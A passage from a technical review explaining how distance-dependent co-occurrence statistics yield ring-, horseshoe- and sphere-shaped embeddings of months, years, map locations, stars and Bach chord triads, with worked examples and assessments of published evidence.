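The third score compares whole vectors. Storan and colleagues predict four coordinates for each month, two on the k = 1 circle and two on the k = 2 circle, with radii from the distance averages. Symmetry does not determine the orientation of each circle, so they first use orthogonal Procrustes alignment to rotate it, and reflect it if necessary, to bring it as close as possible to the measured points. This leaves little room for overfitting, because it adjusts one angle and one choice of direction per circle, while the twelve months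 have 48 coordinates in total.

They then take the cosine of the angle between the predicted and the measured vector for each month. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The average over the twelve months is 0.96, equivalent to an angle of about 16 degrees. (It is 0.90 if every "may" counts as the month.)

Because the alignment step looks for the best fit, even a wrong prediction will score above zero. To measure this effect, Storan and colleagues ran a shuffle test. They assigned the month labels at random, repeated the alignment, and recomputed the average cosine, 500 times in all. The mean was 0.35, and 95% of the shuffles scored below 0.53. So the score of 0.96 depends on the months being in calendar order.

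However, both sides of this comparison come from the same 12-by-12 table. The "measured" vectors are the table's eigenvectors, and the predicted ones are its eigenvectors after averaging the entries for months the same distance apart. A high cosine therefore shows that the month co-occurrences in the text are nearly translation-symmetric. It doesn't show whether training a model produces these vectors, which can only be tested on trained models.

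### Whole passages instead of short windows

Prieto and colleagues have evidence of both kinds, but they count words differently. They divided WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into chunks of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, which gave about 1.6 million chunks for training. For each chunk, they recorded only whether each of 10,000 common words appears in it. They measured the association between two words by the ordinary correlation between their records, instead of using M*.

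The correlations between months are again cyclic. January, for example, correlates more strongly with February and December than with August. Principal component analysis of the twelve month records gives a circle without training a model, so the circle doesn't depend on a 16-word window or on the particular formula for M*.

They then trained an autoencoder with a ReLU to compress each chunk's 10,000 entries into 1,000 numbers and reconstruct them. The weights that encode the months also lie on a circle. To check whether this depends on the nonlinearity, they trained a linear decoder on the compressed numbers, and it recovered the month entries with an R² of 0.98. Seasonal words are part of the same geometry. "Christmas" points in a similar direction to "December", so a chunk containing "December" already provides part of the reconstruction of "Christmas".

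When the autoencoder had more dimensions, the vectors for the months moved towards right angles to one another and the ring disappeared, as it did in the artificial data. The first ten Roman numerals kept their order at sizes where the months had already lost theirs. A ring in the text's correlations therefore does not guarantee a ring in every model trained on that text. The model must also be short of dimensions, or something else must cause it to reuse the correlations.

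The effect also appeared in two experiments with different setups. A small two-layer transformer, trained to list the words that have appeared so far in a passage, arranged the months in an ordered circle. An autoencoder trained on OpenWebText, a collection of general web pages, also formed a ring, which the paper's text describes as the months but the caption describes as the weekdays. The web result is useful because the other month tables here all come from Wikipedia, where dates are unusually common. However, Prieto and colleagues show their month correlations as a picture and give no number comparable to the R² of 0.87.

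### Comparison with Gemma 2 2B

Karkada and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B as their full language model. They gave it twelve prompts of the form "The month of the year is January" and recorded the activation at the last token, a vector of 2,304 numbers, at the end of each of the model's 26 layers. They don't say in their description which layer the published ring comes from.

The paper compares the curve from Corollary 2 with month embeddings from Wikipedia and month activations from Gemma, plotting the leading principal components and the centered Gram matrix for each. In all three, the months form a circle in calendar order, and the Gram matrices have the striped pattern of a circulant matrix. May is out of place in the Wikipedia embeddings because the word has another meaning, so the paper leaves it out when computing their principal components. In Gemma, May appears in its expected position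 because the prompt makes clear that the word is a month.

The decay length of the theoretical curve comes from the Wikipedia counts, not from Gemma's activations, so the agreement is more informative than a fit would be. But the comparison is again by eye, and many kernels that decrease with distance would put the basic circle first. A sharper test would compare the relative sizes of the harmonics in Gemma with the predicted ones, layer by layer.

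### Weekdays, hours and colours

There appears to be no published test of whether the names of weekdays, hours of the day or colours co-occur in text according to cyclic distance, even though the weekday ring is at least as well known in language models as the month ring. For these concepts, the statistical explanation rests on the analogy with months. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 web excerpts that end in a weekday, but they used them to record activations.

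The closest thing to a table of weekday co-occurrences comes from an older paper. *Time after Time in Words* (Louwerse, Raisig and colleagues, 2015) counted how often each pair of weekdays appears within five words in a Google corpus of a trillion words. The researchers took logarithms of the counts and applied multidimensional scaling to make a two-dimensional map, with frequent pairs close together. One axis had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the order of the week, which is the value that swapping one pair of neighbouring days would give. The other axis separated Monday to Thursday from Friday to Sunday.

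The result confirms that the days are in order, but a correlation of 0.96 is too high for an even ring. Projecting seven evenly spaced points on a circle onto any line mixes the early and late days, and the rank correlation stays below 0.8. The map therefore looks more like an open arc, with Sunday some way from Monday. This may be due more to the method than to the week. Louwerse and colleagues used raw counts, without dividing by the counts expected by chance, and a five-word window picks up many fixed phrases. The same procedure gave 0.90 for the months, also too high for an even ring, even though M* places December next to January. Computing M* for the weekdays would settle the question and would take only 28 entries at four distances.

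The published measurements for colours don't include how often colour words co-occur with each other in text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) estimated colour co-occurrence from 300,000 pairs of nearby pixels in photographs. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) used a large crawl of web text, but reduced each colour term's PMI values to a single number that describes how evenly the term's co-occurrences are spread over the vocabulary. That number can't show whether red co-occurs with orange more than with green.

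## Open sequences such as years

Years do not wrap around as months do, so in a list of the years from 1700 to 2020, the first and last are the farthest apart. Karkada and colleagues show that the embeddings of such a sequence still consist of sine and cosine waves. But the waves no longer come in pairs of equal size, and the two largest trace an open arch instead of a circle.

### A table without wrap-around

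Take four consecutive years and suppose that their normalized co-occurrence halves with every year of separation:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Year 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Year 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Year 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each entry depends only on the difference between its row and column indices, so every diagonal is constant. Such a table is a Toeplitz matrix. Circulant matrices are the special case in which the diagonals wrap around.

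The proof for the ring fails here because it relies on every concept having the same set of distances to the others. Year 1 has neighbours on only one side, while year 2 has them on both. Even the constant pattern is no longer an eigenvector, because the outer rows add up to 1.875 and the inner rows to 2.25.

The table still has wave-shaped eigenvectors. Multiplying it by (−1, −0.5, 0.5, 1) gives back exactly (−1, −0.5, 0.5, 1), so this pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. It is a sine wave sampled at −90, −30, 30 and 90 degrees, which makes half a cycle from one end of the sequence to the other. After centering, the next-largest pattern is (1, −1, −1, 1), with eigenvalue 0.56. Scaling both patterns in the usual way gives the coordinates

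- Year 1: (−0.63, 0.38)
- Year 2: (−0.32, −0.38)
- Year 3: (0.32, −0.38)
- Year 4: (0.63, 0.38)

These points form a U, with the years in order along it. The four seasons formed a square, and their sequence differs from that of the years only in that the last season, winter, is next to the first, spring.

*On the Asymptotic Equivalence* (Zhu and Wakin, 2016) proves that as bounded Toeplitz matrices grow, certain circulant matrices come close enough to them that the two sets of eigenvalues behave alike as a whole. The ends of a long sequence therefore matter little when the kernel reaches a fixed number of steps, because they affect an ever smaller share of the table. But when co-occurrence fades over a distance comparable to the whole sequence, the ends affect the leading waves however many points there are, so the theory has to deal with them directly.

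### How the ends select the waves

For the exponential kernel there is an exact solution. De Leeuw (2008), in *A Horseshoe for Multidimensional Scaling*, works it out for any finite number of points, and notes that all the mathematics was at least 50 years old. The method is to look at the inverse of the table, the matrix that undoes multiplication by it. The inverse has the same eigenvectors, and its eigenvalues are one divided by the original ones. For the four years it is

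| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 2 | −0.67 | 1.67 | −0.67 | 0 |
| Year 3 | 0 | −0.67 | 1.67 | −0.67 |
| Year 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.67 | 1.33 |

The inverse of the table connects each year only to its immediate neighbours, although the table itself connects every pair of years. Every row of the inverse except the first and last has the same three nonzero entries. Any wave that advances by an angle α per step satisfies the eigenvector equation in these rows, because the values on either side of a point add up to 2 cos α times the value at that point.

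Only the first and last rows restrict α. They are satisfied exactly when the wave's value one step past the end is q times its value at the end, where q is the factor by which co-occurrence falls per step. The sine wave above meets this condition for q = 0.5, since its last value is sin 90° = 1 and its value one step later is sin 150° = 0.5.

The eigenvalue of a wave with angle α is

λ = (1 − q²) / (1 − 2q cos α + q²)

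The formula is the same as for the wrapped kernel on a ring, but the allowed angles differ. On a ring of n concepts, they are multiples of 360/n degrees, and nearly every angle has both a sine and a cosine wave. De Leeuw shows that on an open line of n concepts, exactly one angle falls in each successive interval of 180/(n + 1) degrees. Each wave therefore has its own eigenvalue, so no two can form a circle.

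### The solution for many points

Proposition 3 of Karkada and colleagues gives the version for a long sequence with closely spaced members. They place the sequence on the interval from −1 to 1 and use the kernel C(d) = e^{−d/σ}, so σ is the distance over which co-occurrence falls by a factor of about 2.7. The table becomes an operation H on functions:

(Hf)(x) = ∫ e^{−|x−y|/σ} f(y) dy, for y from −1 to 1

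Again the inverse is much simpler than H. The second derivative of e^{−|x|/σ} is the same function divided by σ², except at x = 0, where the curve has a corner. The combination

(1 − σ² d²/dx²) / (2σ)

therefore turns the kernel into zero everywhere except for a spike at x = 0. Applied to Hf, it gives back f. An eigenfunction φ with Hφ = λφ must then satisfy

φ = (λ/2σ) × (φ − σ²φ″)

or, after rearranging, φ″ = −k²φ, where k depends on λ. This is the equation of a vibrating spring, and its solutions are sines and cosines with wavenumber k. (Here k is measured in radians per unit of length, so a wave completes k/π cycles between −1 and 1.) Solving for λ gives

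λ = 2σ / (1 + σ²k²)

Slower waves have larger eigenvalues, as on the ring.

The ends then determine which values of k can occur. At x = 1, every other point lies to the left, so moving slightly to the right shrinks every contribution to Hφ at the rate 1/σ. This requires φ′(1) = −φ(1)/σ, and the mirror-image condition holds at x = −1. Reversing the sequence leaves all distances unchanged, so each eigenfunction must be either odd (a sine, with opposite values at the two ends) or even (a cosine, with equal values). For sin(kx), the end condition becomes k cos k = −(sin k)/σ, or

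tan k = −σk (odd modes)

Centering leaves the odd modes alone because their average is already zero. A cosine generally has a nonzero average over the interval, namely (sin k)/k, so the centered even modes have the form cos(kx) − (sin k)/k. Subtracting the average also alters the end condition, which becomes

tan k = k / (1 + σ(1 + σ)k²) (centered even modes)

The relation between λ and k stays the same.

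With σ = 1, the odd condition is tan k = −k, and its first two positive solutions are 2.03 and 4.91. The even condition is tan k = k/(1 + 2k²), with solutions 3.29 and 6.36. The amplitude of each wave is √λ:

| Mode | Type | k | Cycles over the sequence | Amplitude | Share of centered variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | odd | 2.03 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 45% |
| 2 | even | 3.29 | 1.05 | 0.41 | 20% |
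| 3 | odd | 4.91 | 1.56 | 0.28 | 9% |
| 4 | even | 6.36 | 2.02 | 0.22 | 6% |

Unlike the waves on a ring, these don't have to complete a whole number of cycles. Centering also has a larger effect here. On the ring it only removed a constant coordinate, but here it removes a slower even wave, a single broad hump with k = 0.86, and lowers the next even wave's k from 3.43 to 3.29.

### From waves to horseshoes

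Suppose that the sequence is the years from 1700 to 2020 and σ is 1, which means that co-occurrence falls by a factor of 2.7 over 160 years. (This value is only an illustration.) Up to a common scale, five of the years then have these coordinates:

| Year | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | −0.73 | −0.54 | 0.38 |
| 1780 | −0.69 | −0.02 | −0.25 |
| 1860 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
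| 1940 | 0.69 | −0.02 | 0.25 |
| 2020 | 0.73 | −0.54 | −0.38 |

Component 1 separates early years from late years, and component 2 separates the middle of the sequence from both ends. Plotted together, they form an arch, which statisticians call a horseshoe. It starts at the lower left, peaks at 1860 and comes down at the lower right.

The arch resembles a parabola, except that its tips turn slightly inward. Component 1 completes more than half a cycle, so it reaches its maximum of 0.81 around 1984 and then falls to 0.73 by 2020.

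The distances between embeddings also explain why the line has to bend, with no need to solve any equations. The squared distance between two embeddings, 2C(0) − 2C(d), levels off once C(d) is small. With σ = 1, it is 0.79 for years 80 years apart and 1.73 for years 320 years apart, about 2.2 times as much. On a straight line it would be 16 times as much. The line must curve to bring the ends this close together while keeping neighbouring years at their proper distance. *Horseshoes in multi-dimensional scaling*, a short tutorial from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, demonstrates this on artificial points. Multidimensional scaling, which builds a map from a table of distances, recovers the original arrangement from the true distances but produces a horseshoe when the tutorial caps the large ones.

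Other kernels can also produce this shape, and De Leeuw separates the properties responsible. If a symmetric Toeplitz matrix has no repeated eigenvalues, each eigenvector is either odd or even, because reversing the order of the concepts leaves the table unchanged. The exponential table is also totally positive, meaning that the determinants of all its square sub-tables are positive or zero. Its leading eigenvector therefore never changes sign, the next changes sign once, the one after that twice, and so on. Centering destroys the Toeplitz structure and total positivity but preserves the reversal symmetry, which is enough to keep the arch. Total positivity doesn't require equal spacing, and the kernel e^{−d²}, for example, has it for points anywhere on a line.

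Other pairs of components give other figures. In general, a Lissajous curve consists of the points (A sin(at), B sin(bt + δ)) as t varies, so its shape depends on the two frequencies and the offset δ between the waves. On a ring, both frequencies are whole numbers and the curve closes. On an open sequence it has two loose ends. In the example with σ = 1:

- Components 1 and 3 are both odd, so their curve looks the same after a half turn about the centre.
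- Components 2 and 3 trace a fish, with 1860 at the nose. The curve crosses itself near the tail, where 1758 and 1962 land on the same point.
- Components 2 and 4 are both even, so the second half of the sequence retraces the first, and 1700 coincides with 2020.

These coincidences appear only in the two-dimensional plots. In the full space, 1700 and 2020 are far apart along component 1. Karkada and colleagues identify the higher waves with the "ripples" other researchers saw in language models' representations of years and numbers.

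### Horseshoes in votes and genes

Statisticians knew this horseshoe shape decades before anyone looked for it in word embeddings. David Kendall described it in 1970 while working on seriation, the problem of ordering archaeological finds by date. Psychologists call it the Guttman effect, and ecologists see it when the mix of species changes gradually from site to site, for example along a slope. De Leeuw reports that one early author regarded the horseshoe as a mathematical artifact that wastes a dimension, and proposed a method to flatten it.

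Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, explained the horseshoe pattern for votes in the United States House of Representatives. They analysed 669 roll calls from 2005, kept the 401 members who voted on at least 90% of them, and measured the distance d between two members by how often they disagreed. Because d is most meaningful for members who vote alike, they replaced it with 1 − e^{−d}, which compresses large distances. Multidimensional scaling then produced two horseshoes, one for each party. The largest component separated the parties, and each of the next two, with nearly equal eigenvalues of 0.0076 and 0.0063, spread out the members of one party.

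Diaconis and colleagues model the members of a party as points at equal steps along a line from left to right. Each bill has a random cut-off point on the line, and members on opposite sides of it vote differently, so the chance that two members disagree equals the distance between them. The resulting equations are those of Proposition 3 with σ = 2. Diaconis and colleagues use an interval of length 1 and a frequency a, and substituting a = 2k turns both of their conditions into the ones Karkada and colleagues derived for word data. The eigenvalue formulas also agree, apart from a constant factor.

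The tips of the curve also turn inward in the voting data, where Diaconis and colleagues note that the most extreme members sit slightly towards the centre instead of at the very ends. The order along the curve reflects who votes with whom, which isn't quite the same as ideology. For example, the Republicans Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht each took the liberal position on 3 of 20 key votes, but never on the same ones, and they ranked far apart, at 248 and 373.

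Similarly, in genetics, populations that live closer together tend to be more alike. Novembre and Stephens, in *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, point out that the covariance matrix is Toeplitz for populations evenly spaced on a line and circulant for populations evenly spaced around a circle. When they simulated 50 individuals from a row of 100 populations that exchanged migrants, the principal components were waves along the row.

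They also analysed a real case that separates a ring on the map from a ring in the statistics. Greenish warblers live in a band around the Tibetan plateau, and the two ends of the band meet in Siberia, but the birds from the two ends don't interbreed there. Genetically the habitat is therefore a line with two ends. Using 62 genetic markers, Novembre and Stephens found that the first two components trace a horseshoe instead of a circle. The third component had no clear relation to geography, and they found in simulations that small samples tend to blur the higher waves. (Such waves can look like traces of particular migrations, which is why Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, developed a way to correct for them.)

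### The years from 1700 to 2020

Karkada and colleagues tested Proposition 3 on the 321 years from 1700 to 2020, using the same Wikipedia counts as for the months. The block of M* for these years has 51,681 distinct entries. Under translation symmetry, 321 numbers, one for each distance from 0 to 320, would determine all of them. The measured block has the diagonal stripes of a Toeplitz matrix, and the average entry at each distance follows an exponential curve plus a constant.

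The constant is needed because M* is negative at some distances, while a pure exponential is always positive. It does not change the prediction, because centering removes it, as it does on the ring.

Karkada and colleagues estimate σ from the counts and compare the predicted curve with the embeddings. The years form an open, curved band in chronological order, and pairs of components trace the predicted Lissajous curves, apart from small kinks at the two world wars. They report that the theory correctly predicts the wavenumbers and relative amplitudes, and that changing the first or last year has little effect on the shape.

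As with the months, the comparison consists of plots without a score. The wavenumbers hardly depend on σ. For any σ, the first wave completes between half a cycle and one cycle, and the second between 1 and 1.43 cycles. A match in wavenumbers therefore supports the general picture of a symmetric table that fades with distance, but gives little evidence about the exact kernel. The amplitudes are more informative, because the second wave's amplitude ranges from half the first's (for large σ) to equal to it (for small σ).

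Gemma 2 2B shows a similar curve when the prompts have the form "In the year 1776". Its Gram matrix also has extra bright stripes, because the model processes a year one digit at a time and years with the same final digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, produce similar activations. These stripes depend only on the difference between two years, so they are compatible with translation symmetry. But they come from how the model splits up numbers, so they cannot be predicted from co-occurrence counts.

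### Reading the year off the waves

A linear probe predicts a quantity from an embedding by multiplying each coordinate by a fixed weight and adding the results. Gurnee and Tegmark found that such probes can recover dates and places from a language model's activations, even when they use only a few leading components. This may seem surprising if each component rises and falls like a wave, since the year increases steadily.

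The explanation is that a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. On the interval from −1 to 1, the Fourier series of x is

x = (2/π) × ( sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − … )

A probe with access to the first few waves can compute the first few terms of this sum. Its weights can take any value, so the size of each wave in the embedding doesn't matter. The eigenvalues matter only because they determine which waves are among the leading components.

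Proposition 4 turns this into a statement about error. It assumes a periodic lattice, such as a ring, whose eigenvalues decrease with frequency. The best probe then computes the truncated series, and its error is the part that the missing waves would have contributed. For many points on a ring, the n-th harmonic accounts for 6/(π²n²) of the variance of x, which gives

| Harmonics available | Relative squared error | Typical error on a scale of 121 years |
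|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 22 years |
| 2 | 24% | 17 years |
| 5 | 11% | 12 years |
| 10 | 6% | 8 years |

Each harmonic uses two components, but only the sine is useful, because x is odd and the cosine is even. Karkada and colleagues bound the error by about 6/(π²R) after R harmonics, so halving that bound takes roughly twice as many components.

They tested this on the Wikipedia embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020. In each of 100 trials, they fit the probe on 60 randomly chosen years and tested it on 60 others, using different numbers of leading components. The training error fell as components were added, at a rate they say matches the prediction. At 60 components, the probe has as many weights as training examples, so it can fit the training years almost perfectly. The test error peaks at the same point because a perfect fit then requires large, unstable weights. Ridge regularization,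 a standard method that penalizes large weights, removes the peak.

However, the theorem is about rings, and the years form an open sequence, for which the expected error is much smaller. The series converges slowly on a ring because smooth waves are bad at reproducing the jump in position from 1 back to −1 at the seam, and an open sequence has no seam. With the waves of Proposition 3 and σ = 1, the first component alone leaves an error of about 5%, and adding the third brings it below 1%. In the example with four years, the pattern (−1, −0.5, 0.5, 1) already accounts for 98% of the variance of the year.

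So if the embeddings followed Proposition 3 exactly, the error should fall much faster than Proposition 4 suggests. A slower decline may mean that the components of real embeddings are not clean waves, though Karkada and colleagues don't investigate this. The training error is also a poor measure of the rate of decline, because it falls even when the added components are useless. With 60 training examples, each random coordinate would remove about one sixtieth of the variance by chance.

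The error on the test years avoids this problem, but the random split makes the task fairly easy, since most test years have a training year right next to them. Leaving out whole decades would test whether the probe can place a year without nearby training years.

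## Distance-dependent statistics on maps, spheres and musical chords

A place on a map has two coordinates, rather than the one that specifies a month or a year. With only small changes, the argument for the ring also covers maps, the night sky and the chords of a piece of music.

### Grids and plane waves

Place concepts on a square grid of n rows and n columns that wraps around at both pairs of edges, and call the concept in column a and row b (a, b). Karkada and colleagues state Proposition 1 for grids of any dimension. In two dimensions, the eigenvectors are plane waves,

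e^{2πi(k₁a + k₂b)/n}

with one whole number for each direction. A plane wave is constant along parallel straight lines. With (k₁, k₂) = (1, 0) it changes only from column to column, with (0, 1) only from row to row, and with (1, 1) diagonally. The proof is the same as on the ring, because every concept again has the same set of displacements to the others.

Each wave again provides a cosine and a sine, which put the concepts on a circle. If C depends only on straight-line distance, swapping rows and columns leaves the table unchanged, so the (1, 0) and (0, 1) waves have the same eigenvalue. When C falls smoothly with distance, these two waves supply the first four components, which form two circles, one for the column and one for the row. Together they form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

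Real maps have edges, so Karkada and colleagues numerically computed embeddings for open grids of 4 by 4 and 31 by 31 points, using an exponential kernel. In the embeddings, the middle of the grid keeps its shape, but the edges bend. Cross-sections of the finer grid are horseshoe-shaped, like the embeddings of years.

Adding a second dimension also makes it harder to recover positions from the waves. Halving the error bound in Proposition 4 takes about four times as many components, compared with twice as many in one dimension.

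### The 48 contiguous US states

US states are not evenly spaced. Rhode Island has several close neighbours and Montana has few. The proof therefore fails, as it does when May is removed from the months of the year. There is no general formula for the eigenvectors, so Karkada and colleagues compute them numerically.

Uneven spacing also weakens the assumption. The 48 states form 1,128 pairs, and nearly every pair has a different distance, so some function of distance would fit almost any table. The assumption constrains the table only if C is also smooth.

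For their theoretical table, Karkada and colleagues took the centre of each state and used

d = √( (difference in latitude)² + 0.78 × (difference in longitude)² )

M* = 10 e^{−d/20}

with all angles in degrees. The 0.78 allows for the fact that a degree of longitude is shorter than a degree of latitude in the United States. (It should really multiply the longitude before squaring. As written, the formula stretches east–west distances by about 13%.) Washington and Oregon get a value of about 8.4, and Oregon and Maine about 1. Real entries of M* can't exceed 2, but the factor of 10 affects only the overall size of the embeddings. They chose both parameters by eye and report that the eigenvectors look much the same for other choices.

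The resulting patterns vary slowly across the map, though they are not exact plane waves. Karkada and colleagues compared them with the principal components of three models: their Wikipedia word embeddings, Gemma 2 2B, and EmbeddingGemma, a 308-million-parameter model that turns a whole text into one vector. The inputs to the last two were sentences such as "The location of the US state New York". The leading patterns agree well by eye. For Gemma 2 2B, the comparison skips the first component, which separates out states with two-token names, such as West Virginia and North Dakota. The geographic pattern dominates the Gram matrices, but they also contain signals unrelated to geography.

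This evidence is weaker than the evidence for months and years, because Karkada and colleagues assumed the kernel instead of measuring it, and many kernels that fall smoothly with distance would produce slow waves.

The pattern could also come from other words. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) recovers the coordinates of places around the world from static word vectors and examines which words carry the information. Eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "organising", and western places are closer to the names of American universities. Individual words correlate with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45. Place names can therefore line up geographically because of the other words they appear with, even if the names rarely appear together.

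### Waves on a sphere

On a sphere, relative position means the angle θ between two points as seen from the centre. If M* depends only on θ, rotating the whole sphere leaves it unchanged. The eigenvectors are then spherical harmonics, which play the role of sines and cosines. They come in blocks of 2ℓ + 1, where the whole number ℓ is the degree:

- ℓ = 0 is the constant pattern, which centering removes.
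- ℓ = 1 consists of the three coordinates x, y and z.
- ℓ = 2 consists of five quadratic patterns: xy, yz, xz, x² − y² and 3z² − 1.
- ℓ = 3 consists of seven cubic patterns.

Rotations turn the members of a block into mixtures of one another, so all the members have the same eigenvalue. The ℓ = 1 block gives each word three coordinates proportional to its true position, which puts the words on a sphere. In the ℓ = 2 block, opposite points on the sphere coincide, just as January and July do on the k = 2 circle of the months.

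Storan and colleagues give the eigenvalue as

λ_ℓ = ½ ∫ C(t) P_ℓ(t) dt, for t from −1 to 1

where t = cos θ and P_ℓ is a Legendre polynomial. The first two after the constant are P₁ = t and P₂ = (3t² − 1)/2. As an example, take C(t) = (1 + t)²/4, which is 1 for identical positions, 0.25 at a right angle and 0 for opposite points. Then λ₁ = 1/6, λ₂ = 1/30, and all higher eigenvalues are zero. The ℓ = 1 block contributes 3 × 1/6 = 0.5 to the centered variance and the ℓ = 2 block 5 × 1/30 = 0.17, so the plain sphere accounts for 75%.

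These formulas are exact for a continuous sphere and approximate for a finite set of words. Storan and colleagues give more weight to objects in sparse regions to compensate for uneven coverage.

### The night sky in language models

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, found such a sphere. They took the 85 brightest stars, all 88 official constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They put each of the 188 names into 25 unfinished sentences, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and recorded the activation at the last token in seven open-weight models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They then predicted each object's position using a linear regression on the leading principal components, fitted to all the other objects. The regression worked well in six of the models, explaining up to 65–85% of the variance, with median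 errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. For comparison, a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested whether the models had instead stored a flat star chart, whose coordinates are declination and right ascension, the sky's versions of latitude and longitude. On such a chart, right ascension jumps from 360 degrees to 0 at one edge, so stars on either side of the jump are far apart, though they are close together in the sky. When the researchers fitted the distances between activations with the coordinates of both layouts, right ascension got a weight of zero or less.

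The sphere depends strongly on the prompt. With generic sentences such as "the temperature of X is", the first eight components contained almost no information about position. One possible reason is that the last activation is used to predict the next word. When a sentence should be completed with the name of a neighbouring star, stars close to each other have similar likely completions, and that alone could make their activations similar.

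A model does not need this geometry to give accurate star coordinates. The outlier, gpt-oss-120b, located over 70% of the objects to within one degree when prompted for coordinates directly, although its activations barely show the sphere.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich left open whether co-occurrence statistics explain their result. Storan and colleagues took up the question using activations from Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model. They averaged over the 25 prompts and computed the Gram matrix of the 188 objects at layer 72, where a linear probe recovers positions best. They sorted the pairs into 10-degree bins of angular separation and replaced each entry with its bin's average. The bin averages explain about half the variance (R² = 0.49), compared with 0.002 for shuffled objects. Calendar distance explained 87% of the variance for the months on text8, but that figure includes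 the diagonal, which is excluded here.

The eigenvectors come in the predicted order. The first four belong mainly to ℓ = 1 and the next four to ℓ = 2, followed by ℓ = 3. The first block should contain only three, but it has an extra one because the first component mostly separates stars from constellations. Storan and colleagues therefore searched the first four components for the three-dimensional subspace closest to the ℓ = 1 harmonics. The average cosine between predicted and measured vectors was 0.92 (about 23 degrees), compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects. For ℓ = 2, a search of components 5 to 12 gave 0.73, compared with 0.17 for shuffled objects. The blocks appear in this order in five of the seven models. Mixtral-8x22B is borderline, and gpt-oss-120b again doesn't fit.

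The spherical harmonics that Storan and colleagues describe are compatible with the sphere that Berdnikov and Liokumovich found, because the ℓ = 1 block is that sphere. Storan and colleagues nevertheless present their account as a correction, arguing that the representation consists of spherical harmonics and is not a sphere. The important new evidence is the ℓ = 2 block, because storing only three coordinates would not require it.

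### Four astronomy guides

The evidence about the sky so far does not involve word counts. To connect the sphere to text, Storan and colleagues searched 24 public-domain astronomy books for ones in which M* correlates with cos θ. They found four, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.45, including *A Field Book of the Stars* (1907) and *Astronomy with an Opera-Glass* (1888). Guides like these direct the reader from one object to another nearby. The four books contain 131,000 words in total and mention 39 objects often enough to include in the analysis. The text8 extract is 130 times as long, but its correlation is only 0.01, mainly because names such as Algol, Peacock and Mimosa usually mean something else there.

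The embeddings computed from the four guides match the ℓ = 1 harmonics with an average cosine of 0.55. Shuffled positions give 0.22 on average, and 95% of shuffles score below 0.32. For ℓ = 2 the cosine is 0.39, barely above the corresponding 95% mark of 0.35. (The small sample may explain why the guides do worse than Mistral, according to a simulation by Storan and colleagues.)

The way the books were selected makes 0.55 less impressive than it looks. P₁ is cos θ, so choosing books whose M* correlates with cos θ is close to choosing books with a large ℓ = 1 eigenvalue, and the shuffle test doesn't repeat this selection. The guides do show that some ordinary prose about the sky has the required statistics, but it is still unknown whether Mistral's training text has them.

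### Transposing and inverting chords

One can count how often chords occur near each other in music, just as one can for words in text. Western music divides the octave into twelve notes a semitone apart. Theorists number them from C = 0 to B = 11 and give notes that are whole octaves apart the same number. A major triad consists of a root and the notes 4 and 7 semitones above it, so C major is {0, 4, 7}. In a minor triad, the middle note is 3 semitones above the root. There are twelve triads of each kind, one for each root.

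Crans, Fiore and Satyendra (2007), in *Musical Actions of Dihedral Groups*, describe two kinds of operation on triads:

- Transposition adds the same number to every note. Adding 2 turns C major into D major.
- Inversion subtracts every note from the same number. Subtracting from 0 turns {0, 4, 7} into {0, 8, 5}, which is F minor. (Musicians also use "inversion" for putting a different note of the chord in the bass, which is unrelated.)

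There are twelve transpositions, counting transposition by zero, and twelve inversions. For any two triads, exactly one of these 24 operations turns the first into the second. If transposition leaves the statistics unchanged, then C major and G major have the same entry in M* as D major and A major. If inversion also leaves them unchanged, F minor and B-flat minor have this entry too.

Storan and colleagues tested this on 371 chorales by Bach, which contain 24,374 chords, 78% of them major or minor triads. They counted chords within three places of each other and computed M* for the 24 triads, which gives 300 distinct entries. For each proposed symmetry, they averaged the entries that should be equal and calculated R² as for the months:

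| Assumed symmetry | Free numbers | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Transposition only | 26 | 0.830 |
| Transposition and inversion | 19 | 0.822 |
| One even circle of 24 chords | 13 | 0.699 |
| Each major chord merged with its relative minor | 7 | 0.632 |
| Moves that keep two notes (PLR) | 19 | 0.442 |

Adding inversion removes seven free numbers with almost no loss of accuracy. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to 0.822. The PLR symmetry comes from three moves that each change one note of a triad, such as C major to A minor. Crans and colleagues show that these moves generate a group with the same abstract structure as the transpositions and inversions. The PLR symmetry also leaves 19 free numbers but explains only about half as much, so the good fit depends on what the operations do to actual chords.

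The symmetry also reduces the amount of data needed. The table with 19 free numbers, built from only 12 chorales, predicted the embeddings of held-out chorales with a cosine of 0.89. The raw table needed about 50 chorales to do as well.

### Why the chords follow the circle of fifths

In the planes that matter for these chorales, the theory predicts two circles, one for the major chords and one for the minor chords. Transposition alone would allow different radii, but inversion makes them equal. The corpus determines how far one circle is rotated relative to the other. In the plane with wavenumber h, which runs from 1 to 5, each semitone adds 30h degrees to a chord's angle.

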